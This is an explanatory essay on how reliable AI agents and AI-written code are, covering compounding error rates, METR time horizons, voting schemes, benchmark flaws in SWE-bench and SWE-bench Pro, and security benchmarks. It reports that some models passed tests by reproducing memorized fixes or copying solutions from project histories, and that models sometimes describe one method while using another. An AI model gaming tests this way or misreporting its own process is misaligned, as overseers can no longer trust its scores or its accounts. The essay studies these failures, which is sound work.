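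There are many correct ways to write most programs. For example, quicksort, a common sorting method, divides a list in two and sorts each part separately. Swapping the two lines that sort the parts changes the order of the work but not the result.

Weak tests that missed the damage probably explain some of the result, but not all of it. Schulte and colleagues compared programs with tests of different quality. Four small sorting programs, whose tests ran every line, still passed their tests after 26.7% of the changes. Four other programs, each with between 1,608 and 13,494 tests, passed after 29.8%. The figure was 43.7% for programs taken from ordinary use, most of which had much less thorough tests.

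The researchers also examined by hand 35 surviving versions of another sorting program, bubble sort. All 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spaces they printed between numbers, ten changed internal values that didn't affect the result, and six did unnecessary work. The other seven had similarly harmless changes.

This is good evidence that programs are less fragile than people often assume, but a program can pass its tests and still be incorrect. Bubble sort is unusually easy to test, so we can learn little about larger programs from the check by hand. The pass rate also depends heavily on the test. In another experiment in the same study, 84.8% of the changed versions of bubble sort passed when the researchers required them only to compile and run without crashing, compared with roughly a quarter when the researchers also checked the output. So more than half of the random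 changes produced a program that ran normally but gave wrong answers.

Schulte and colleagues also planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and set aside the tests that would reveal them. They generated 5,000 changed versions of each program that passed the remaining tests. In eight of the programs, at least one version happened to fix a planted bug. Versions with and without the bug had passed the same tests, so passing them did not show whether the bug had been fixed.

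The imaginary program with one wrong line in 1,000 therefore has a fair chance of working, but it would be unwise to count on this, because about two thirds of the random changes in the study made a test fail. People and language models also don't make mistakes at random. Their mistakes tend to look plausible, which can make them harder to notice than a randomly deleted line.

### Why 95% accuracy is too low at an airport

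Recognising faces is a typical task for a neural network, but some uses of it can tolerate very few errors. An article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering gives the example of Atlanta's airport, which more than two million people pass through every week. If a system with 95% accuracy compared them with pictures of suspected terrorists, it would make more than 100,000 mistakes a week. Almost all of these would be false alarms, because hardly any travellers are terrorists.

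The article doesn't work out how often an alarm would be right, but this is easy to do with an assumed number of suspects. Let b be the share of travellers who are on the list, d the share of listed people whom the system flags, and f the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged person is really on the list is

P = db / (db + f(1 − b))

Suppose 20 of the two million travellers are on the list, so b is one in 100,000. If 95% accuracy means d is 0.95 and f is 0.05, the system flags 19 of the 20 suspects and 99,999 innocent travellers. Only about one alarm in 5,300 is correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the system would have to flag no more than about one innocent traveller in 100,000.

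Overall accuracy is a poor measure for such a task, because a system that never flagged anyone would be 99.999% accurate but would find no suspects.

Guards can catch false alarms by comparing the traveller with the picture, but this takes time. At two minutes per person, 100,000 checks a week would take over 3,300 hours, the work of more than 80 full-time employees. Innocent people would also face delays and searches. The formula for expected loss leaves out these burdens because it includes only unnoticed errors.

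The 95% figure is illustrative, and a better system would raise fewer false alarms. But the task tolerates little error mainly because suspects are rare, which better software does not change. Someone sorting family photographs would probably be satisfied with the same system, because an album contains only a few people, each of whom appears often, and the owner can correct a wrong name in a second.

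### How low do required error rates go?

Regulators and standards bodies set explicit limits on errors that can kill people. A presentation by the International Electrotechnical Commission (2022) on its standard for safety-related electronic systems defines tolerable risk as risk that is accepted in a given context, based on society's current values. The limits are therefore partly a social choice, although engineers do the calculations.

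According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aviation's target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours comes from an overall goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours due to failures of aircraft systems. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the overall rate equally among them gives one per billion hours for each. The 100 is a round number rather than a count, so the target is only roughly right.

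The FAA effectively bans aircraft designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic. It tells manufacturers to assume that any one part can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. The same aircraft can contain equipment with no limit on how likely it is to fail, such as the passengers' entertainment system, as long as its failure cannot affect safety.

Other industries often use four safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*, an overview from the Irish engineering profession's main body, lists limits on failures per hour for systems that work continuously, and on failures per demand for systems that act only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown. The table gives the highest failure rate that each limit allows.

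| Use | Highest acceptable rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detection and similar tasks done by a neural network | 10% average error, which the researchers accepted without any formal limit | Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues |
| Passenger entertainment on an aircraft | No limit | FAA |
| Aircraft failure that slightly increases the crew's workload | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours | FAA |
| Emergency system at SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands | Engineers Ireland |
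| Emergency system at SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands | Engineers Ireland |
| Aircraft failure that may injure passengers | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours | FAA |
| Continuous safety system at SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | Engineers Ireland |
| Aircraft failure that may kill a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million flight hours | FAA |
| Continuous safety system at SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | Engineers Ireland |
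| Aircraft failure that may kill many people, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion flight hours | FAA |

Rabanser and colleagues give a stricter figure for SIL 4, a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. That figure is the lower end of the range for emergency systems in Engineers Ireland's table.

These rates suit parts that wear out or break at random better than they suit software. A programming mistake is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the aircraft meets the conditions that trigger it. For complex systems that rely on software, the FAA therefore considers calculated probabilities but also expects manufacturers to plan how they will find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and code.

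## What becomes of a small error rate over many steps and many runs?

Aviation regulators set their limits per flight hour because a risk that is tiny in one hour adds up over years of flying. Risk also adds up when an AI agent works through a long task, or when a company runs the same agent thousands of times.

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which have to be right, and each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, the chance of getting three right is p × p × p, and so on, which gives

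success = pⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. To have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps, it needs a per-step success rate of 0.5^(1/1000), or about 99.93%, which is one error in roughly 1,400 steps.

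A task ten times as long needs a per-step error rate about ten times lower for the same chance of success. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore increases the length of task an agent can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693, though a test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that progress can therefore appear to be slowing on benchmarks made of short tasks when it isn't.

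### LeCun's argument against language models

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this arithmetic to argue that language models would not lead to reliable AI. If each token has a probability e of making the answer unacceptable, an answer of n tokens stays acceptable with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun thought only a major redesign could fix this.

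If e is 1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens, or very roughly 750 words, would be acceptable about once in 23,000 attempts. Models do far better than that. The formula follows from its premises, so either e is much smaller than 1% or the premises are wrong.

A model that errs on 1% of steps completes 37% of 100-step tasks if errors are independent and equally likely at every step. If it instead makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 57% of the tasks, because more of its errors occur in tasks that have already failed.

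Some errors can be repaired, contrary to the other premise. A model that writes out its reasoning can notice and correct a wrong step, and crash messages, tests and proofs can expose other errors. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, its effective error rate falls from ε to ε(1 − r). With an error rate of 1% and nine errors in ten repaired, the agent completes 90% of 100-step tasks. It completes only 37% of 1,000-step tasks, about the same share as for 100-step tasks without repair.

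In this example, repair at a fixed rate therefore lets an agent complete tasks about ten times longer with the same chance of success, though that chance still falls exponentially with length. A weaker form of LeCun's argument still holds. As long as some chance of unrepaired error remains at every step, an agent will usually fail once a task reaches a certain length. The argument doesn't establish whether that length is a paragraph or a month's work.

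### Does an agent have a half-life?

METR measures that length for software tasks. It estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, has an agent attempt the tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is defined the same way. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

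Toby Ord (2025), a researcher at Oxford, suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the agents' results follow the simple formula, with minutes of human work in place of steps. If the chance of failing is the same in every minute, each agent has a half-life h, as a radioactive substance does, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

By this formula, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The half-life is the same thing as the 50% horizon. Setting S(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

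t = h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322h

As a rough check, if an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of three stretches of work, its chance of completing all three is 0.8³, or 51%. This prediction is easy to test because it doesn't depend on how capable the agent is.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | h | 0.322h | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
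| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

All these figures come from METR's original set of tasks; the two for GPT-5 appear in *tdko's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user tdo (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model when Ord wrote, and its ratio of 0.25 was within the margin of error. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of at most 0.25.

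Opus 4.5 doesn't fit a constant failure rate. Given its 50% horizon, a constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate is 27 minutes. A constant rate also predicts that Opus 4.5 would fail 6% of 27-minute tasks, while METR estimates that it failed 20%, about three times as many.

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that replaced his formula with

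S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, the 80% horizon should be 0.15 of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too long. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k than other models, which would have explained the gap. Its k was not lower, and he wrote that he was "pretty puzzled". He suggested that the data on any single model might be too noisy.

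### Easy tasks and hard tasks of the same length

A falling curve across many tasks can mislead about what happens within one task. Ord noted in 2025 that some tasks may be easier than others per minute of human work. Suppose the agent's failure rate is constant within every task, with a half-life of one hour for half of the tasks and ten hours for the other half. Over the whole set, its 50% horizon is 156 minutes and its 80% horizon is 38 minutes, a ratio of 0.24. The hard tasks cause early failures, which shorten the 80% horizon, and the easy ones keep the success rate up at longer durations.

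METR's repeated runs show that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how reliably an agent completes them. If GPT-5 had an even chance of success on every task at its 50% horizon, six runs would all succeed or all fail on about 3% of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

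Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind METR fits can never rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, however good the data. Repeated runs are more informative. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding four times in a row at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a comparable four-hour task. The horizon for four successes in a row should then be four times shorter than the ordinary one. A separate analysis that Zhao cites found it only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which means that making a task longer hurt agents more than making them repeat it.

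For the five strongest models in METR's original data, Zhao's estimates suggest that the failure rate rises with task length, the opposite of what one would expect if agents became less likely to fail as they went along. The result is less secure for METR's later data, where it disappears if one analyzes tasks with measured human times separately from tasks with estimated ones. It also depends on assumptions that one can't confirm from METR's data, such as the independence of runs. A rising rate could mean that mistakes pile up during a task, or that a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent.

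The uncertainty matters most for anyone who needs high reliability. For Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while Ord's later formula with a k of 0.6 implies about 15 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### Where METR's measurements stand

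In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the new set, which raised the time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11%. But when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger set.

Estimating a 50% horizon requires tasks on both sides of it, including many that the agent fails. With so few tasks of a day or longer, an estimate of a 20-hour horizon depends largely on the shape of the fitted curve. METR had acknowledged in March, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), that the estimates were becoming more sensitive to such modelling choices. Correcting one statistical mistake had just cut the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

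The human times are uncertain as well. METR averages the times of people who completed a task and leaves out those who failed. In a LessWrong reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

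Even a correct time horizon is an uneven measure of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, presents new measurements that include much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Press accounts give the main results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every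 3.6 months. Models did worse on the tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly.

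*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports figures OpenAI released from its researchers' own work. Agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share was 35%, up from 13%. If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of work, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, and they would complete only about 21% of the longer tasks. One would expect a milder decline from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, and these tasks were mixed. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a model's training and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

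If agents complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on this work is hours at most, far short of a week. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures should replace forecasts based on METR's benchmark, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. He is right that the benchmark's tasks are tidier than ordinary work. But OpenAI's figures are also biased, because its researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. If they choose harder tasks as the agents improve, the figures will understate the progress.

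### What happens after the first mistake?

To measure the failure rate within a task, researchers need to change the task's length while keeping everything else the same. Sinha and colleagues built a task in which a model only had to look up numbers in a table and keep a running total. They supplied the table and the plan, so any failure came from carrying out the steps.

Models that handled single steps well still failed at tasks with many steps. Sinha and colleagues found that this was partly because a model became more likely to err when its earlier errors were still in the text it was working from, an effect they call self-conditioning. Longer text alone did not explain the effect, and it occurred in larger models too. Models that reasoned before answering were less affected and could carry out much longer tasks in one go.

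Self-conditioning means that errors are not independent, but it doesn't change pⁿ, because if one error ruins the task, the task has already failed by the time the error rate rises. The effect is harmful when errors can be repaired, since each mistake left in the record makes the next one more likely and the repair harder. A practical remedy is to restart from a clean record of the work so far, without the failed attempts.

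*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared tasks of increasing length more broadly, across 10,664 recorded attempts. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a steady percentage loss per step fit the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop. In the other eight, the model was almost perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly. The type of task mattered nearly as much as the model. The simple formula is therefore a reasonable first guess for repetitive work, but an engineer who has seen an agent succeed at 50 steps cannot assume that it will decline gradually beyond them.

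### A million steps without an error

The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. To have an even chance of completing it without a mistake, a model would need an error rate of at most about one in 1.5 million moves, far lower than any language model could be expected to achieve unaided. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that completed it. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) attributes this success to dividing the task into single steps and taking a vote on each one.

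For each step, the system asks a language model for an answer again and again until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If k is 3 and the answers are A, A, B, A, A, then A wins by four votes to one. When there are only two candidate answers and each vote is right with probability p, the chance that the right answer wins is

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Swapping every vote in any sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one. The odds in favour of the right answer are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to 1.

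If p is 99%, the odds that a single vote is right are 99 to 1. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the odds of getting a step right to 970,299 to 1, which gives a 36% chance of getting a million steps right. A lead of four raises the odds to about 96 million to 1 and the chance to 99%. This takes slightly more than four votes per step on average, since the votes nearly always agree. Even if each vote were wrong one time in ten, a lead of eight would give a 98% chance, with about ten votes per step.

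Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds that the leading answer is right, so k only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. Raising k this slowly is enough to prevent the exponential decline in success that remains when errors are repaired at a fixed rate, and the total computation grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

The calculation assumes that wrong votes are random errors. If the model gets a particular step wrong 60% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes gives the right answer only a 16% chance of winning, and requiring a lead of eight reduces this to 4%, so one such step in a million would probably ruin the whole task. Shortcuts cause this kind of error because they give the same wrong answer to the same input each time.

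The steps also have to be small. At 99% per step, a block of 100 steps comes out right only 37% of the time, so votes on whole blocks could easily favour a wrong answer. And someone has to know in advance what the steps are. In the Tower of Hanoi, the position of the disks and a well-known rule determine the next move, and two answers are easy to compare. But METR describes a typical long task as repeatedly debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. Nobody can list those steps beforehand, and two good engineers might take different ones. The million-step result shows that unreliable parts can carry out a known procedure reliably, but the voting doesn't find the procedure.

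### The same task five times

Reliability over many runs follows the same arithmetic as reliability over many steps. A company that runs an agent with a 99.9% success rate 1,000 times a day should expect about one failure a day. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance that five runs all succeed is p⁵, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. When p is 0.6, these are 8% and 99%. One success may be enough for a researcher looking for a proof that a computer can check, but an airline's customers need the agent to get it right every time.

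The Princeton reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues is based on repeated runs. Its general assistance benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, because earlier work had found errors in the rest. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety.

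Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², which falls steeply when runs disagree. They average it over tasks. Suppose an agent receives the same valid refund request five times and grants it three times. Then p, the share of runs that succeed, is 0.6, and the score is 0.2², or 0.04. If the agent grants the refund four times, the score is 0.36. Two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the score is twice that probability minus 1. When p is 0.6, two runs agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% for two fair coin flips.

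Because the formula is applied to only five runs, the published scores make erratic agents look slightly more consistent than they are. An agent whose true success rate is one half should score 0, but by luck it will sometimes succeed four or five times out of five, so its average score will be 0.2.

In the same study, accuracy rose substantially over the two years, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents got better at estimating their average chance of success but not consistently better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and on GAIA some of the newest models were worse at this than earlier ones. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but some did noticeably worse when given the same instructions in different words. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, though here too reliability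 improved less than accuracy.

Part of the lag comes from the choice of metrics. An old model might always solve half of its tasks and never solve the others, which gives it an accuracy of 50% and a perfect consistency of 1. Suppose a new model still always solves the first half and now solves each of the others 60% of the time. Its accuracy is 80%, but its consistency has fallen to 0.52, even though it is at least as good on every task. Models learning to do harder things will pass through this stage, and it will lower their consistency scores.

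Rabanser and colleagues argue that a user can plan around a model that fails on a fixed set of tasks, whereas one that fails at random needs watching on every task. This is a good argument when the agent works unsupervised, but a weaker one when a checker can reject bad outputs and the user can run the agent again. The researchers also score how similar an agent's sequence of actions is from run to run, which helps auditors but penalises an agent for finding two good routes to the same result. They accept that such choices are subjective and that users may want to leave that metric out.

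The newest models in the study are from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The only comparable figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from OpenAI. IBTimes UK reported that the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts on AA-AnalystAgent, a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. If every question were equally hard, the model's accuracy on a single attempt would be about 91%, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.625. If it always answered the same questions correctly and always failed the rest, its single-attempt accuracy would be 62.5%. An analyst would have to check every answer in the first case, but in the second could learn which questions not to give the model.

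## How often is code written by AI systems wrong, and in what way?

An agent's success rate depends on what counts as success. For code, success usually means passing a set of tests, so a benchmark score is the share of tasks on which the model's code passed. That share can differ a good deal from the share on which the code was right.

SWE-bench, long the most widely cited coding benchmark, takes its problems from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts with an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature that the project's developers later dealt with. The model gets the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to that code. The patch must pass every test in two groups that the model has not seen. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Tests in the second group already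 pass on the old code and check that the patch has broken nothing else.

The developers who fixed the issue wrote these tests to check their own solution. They had no reason to make the tests fair to someone who solved the problem in another way.

### When the tests are wrong

OpenAI tried to remove the unfair problems in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and the 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9% and had risen by only six points in six months, so OpenAI looked at the problems that models still failed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

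Most of these flaws made the tests reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One issue is a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails at the import. In another 18.8%, the tests checked things the description never mentioned. For example, the original fix for one problem corrected three bugs in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The model was told about only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

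The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If the other problems are sound, a model that resolved every issue as written but did not meet the hidden requirements would score about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

A model can also pass an unfair test if it has memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that was not in the issue, yet the model's written reasoning included the parameter and the software version that introduced it. With some prompting, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced original fixes or problem descriptions in detail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

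OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the tasks broken (27.4%), and experienced engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, describes an independent audit in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable as posed.

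Some tests in SWE-bench Pro were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. This is false acceptance, where a checker lets a wrong output through. The engineers considered weak tests the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI-assisted audit put the figure at 4.1%. Models could also pass by copying solutions from the projects' own change histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some had done so, and that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for this reason.

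A model that passes 80.3% of the tasks when at least 27.4% are broken must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the whole set. With the engineers' count, the figure is at least 14%. Strict tests lower a score, while weak tests and remembered answers raise it. No one can tell from the score how large each effect is, so a pass rate of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of the code is wrong.

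### Would the project accept the patch?

In real projects, code has to pass the tests and also satisfy the maintainers, the developers who read proposed changes and decide which to accept. METR has twice measured how much difference this review makes.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Its patches passed the maintainers' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code. Four of the 15 had passed all the hidden tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its central logic. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to finish a patch that had passed. The original developers took 1.3 hours on average for the whole task, so the model had still done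 much of the work.

In the second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches written by five models, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they approved only 68% of the human ones.

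METR divided each model's approval rate by this 68% figure to correct for the maintainers' strictness, so an approval rate of 34% counted as 50%. Even after this correction, the models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

A rejected patch is not necessarily faulty. The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches, but they rated about 85% of all the human patches as at least 80% of the way to an acceptable change, so many of the rejections must have been over small problems. Some of the models' patches were also rejected only for their style or for not following the project's conventions. Others passed every test but broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the issue.

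The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the problems. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, and maintainers could judge current models quite differently.

### Faults that ordinary tests do not look for

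A program can do everything its user asked and still let a stranger read the user's files. Security depends on worst-case performance, because an attacker searches for an input that does harm. Tests of the requested feature will not reveal the flaw, because they check typical inputs.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark that tests separately whether code works and whether it is secure. The researchers searched the histories of open-source projects for changes that had repaired a security hole. For each one, they went back to the version before the repair and removed the whole feature that contained the hole. An agent then had to write the feature from a description of what it should do. One set of tests checked whether the feature worked, and another, based on the tests that came with the repair, checked whether the hole was back. The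 researchers reviewed every security test by hand and rewrote those that demanded one particular solution, which avoids the main flaw of SWE-bench.

The benchmark has 186 such tasks. The agent that wrote the most working code, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, produced a working feature in 57% of them, but about four in five of those features were insecure, so only 11.8% of the tasks ended with a feature that was both working and secure.

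In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Some accounts have no usable password, but the secure version runs a password check anyway so that the answer always takes about the same time. The agent's version returned the right answer for these accounts at once, so it passed the ordinary tests, but an attacker who measures the delay can find out which usernames exist.

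*Capability Without Security*, by the independent researcher Ilya Kabanov, tested newer models on 200 SusVibes tasks. Express Computer reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two of Google's Gemini models wrote working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for the previous generation. Only 24% to 36% of the solutions both worked and avoided the vulnerability. The security company Checkmarx, which sells tools that look for such vulnerabilities, commissioned the study but says it had no part in the design or the conclusions.

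The report describes that last share as flat, but in Zhao and colleagues' main comparison no agent scored above 12.9%. The two studies used different models and their tasks were not identical, so the difference in results may or may not reflect real progress. In both studies, most of the working code was insecure.

Kabanov also tried several ways of getting safer code.

| What the model was asked to do | Working and secure |
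|---|---|
| Write the feature | 24–36% |
| Follow security best practices as well | 1–8 points more |
| List possible threats before writing | 43–49% |
| List threats first and review the code for security afterwards | 47–56% |

The last method took four to five times as much computing as just writing the code. Zhao and colleagues had found hints less useful. When they told their agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid, the share of secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, and slightly fewer solutions worked.

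Lack of security knowledge does not seem to be the main cause, so a model's good explanation of how to write secure code is weak evidence that its code is secure. In several of Kabanov's cases, a model named the right defence in its planning notes and then left it out of the code. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, also found that models could recognise a security principle and still fail to apply it. There was a similar gap when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it adds, since it described carrying the 1 but used another method.

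Veracode, another company that sells security scanning, publishes more favourable figures. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* reports its results for October 2026. Across 18 models, 62% of the code was secure, up from 56% in the previous edition. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did best, at 73% each. Veracode tested only four types of weakness, and most of the gain came from cross-site scripting. In this type, an attacker gets a website to run code in a visitor's browser. Veracode considers it the easiest type to fix by recognising patterns. The models made no such progress on weaknesses that require following data through several functions.

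The researchers picked tasks where a security mistake was likely, so these percentages don't measure how much of all AI-written code is vulnerable. Much ordinary code, such as a script that renames photos, gives an attacker very little to exploit. The figures do show that the fact that a program works is poor evidence that it is secure.

### Does a translation keep its meaning?

*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from the security firm Trail of Bits, rejects the comparison of language models to compilers. People who expect programmers to stop reading the code that models write often make this comparison, because few programmers read the machine instructions that a compiler produces. But a compiler has to preserve the meaning of the program it translates, and everyone agrees that it has a bug when it doesn't, whereas a language model comes with no such guarantee.

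The essay's example is a C function that adds 1 to a whole number. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 all translated it into Python as "return n + 1". But a C integer has a maximum size, and the language does not define what happens if the addition goes past it. The result might wrap round to a negative number, or the program might crash. In Python the number gets bigger. None of the models' answers mentioned this difference.

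This example is weaker than it looks, because the Python function gives the same answer as C wherever C defines one, so one could call the translation correct. Unsigned integers are a better example, because C defines them to return to 0 after the maximum. Adding 1 to a 32-bit counter at 4,294,967,295 gives 0 in C but 4,294,967,296 in the obvious Python version. A program that relies on the counter returning to 0 would then misbehave, perhaps after running correctly for months.

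The essay is right that the code alone may not contain enough information for a faithful translation. The original programmer may have known that the number would always stay small, or relied on what one compiler did, and a human translator would have to ask. The agents that moved Bun from Zig to Rust had similar trouble with lines that look alike in the two languages.

### What happens when a company uses the code?

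Benchmarks use tasks that someone selected. Records from working companies avoid this problem, though they measure faults less directly.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

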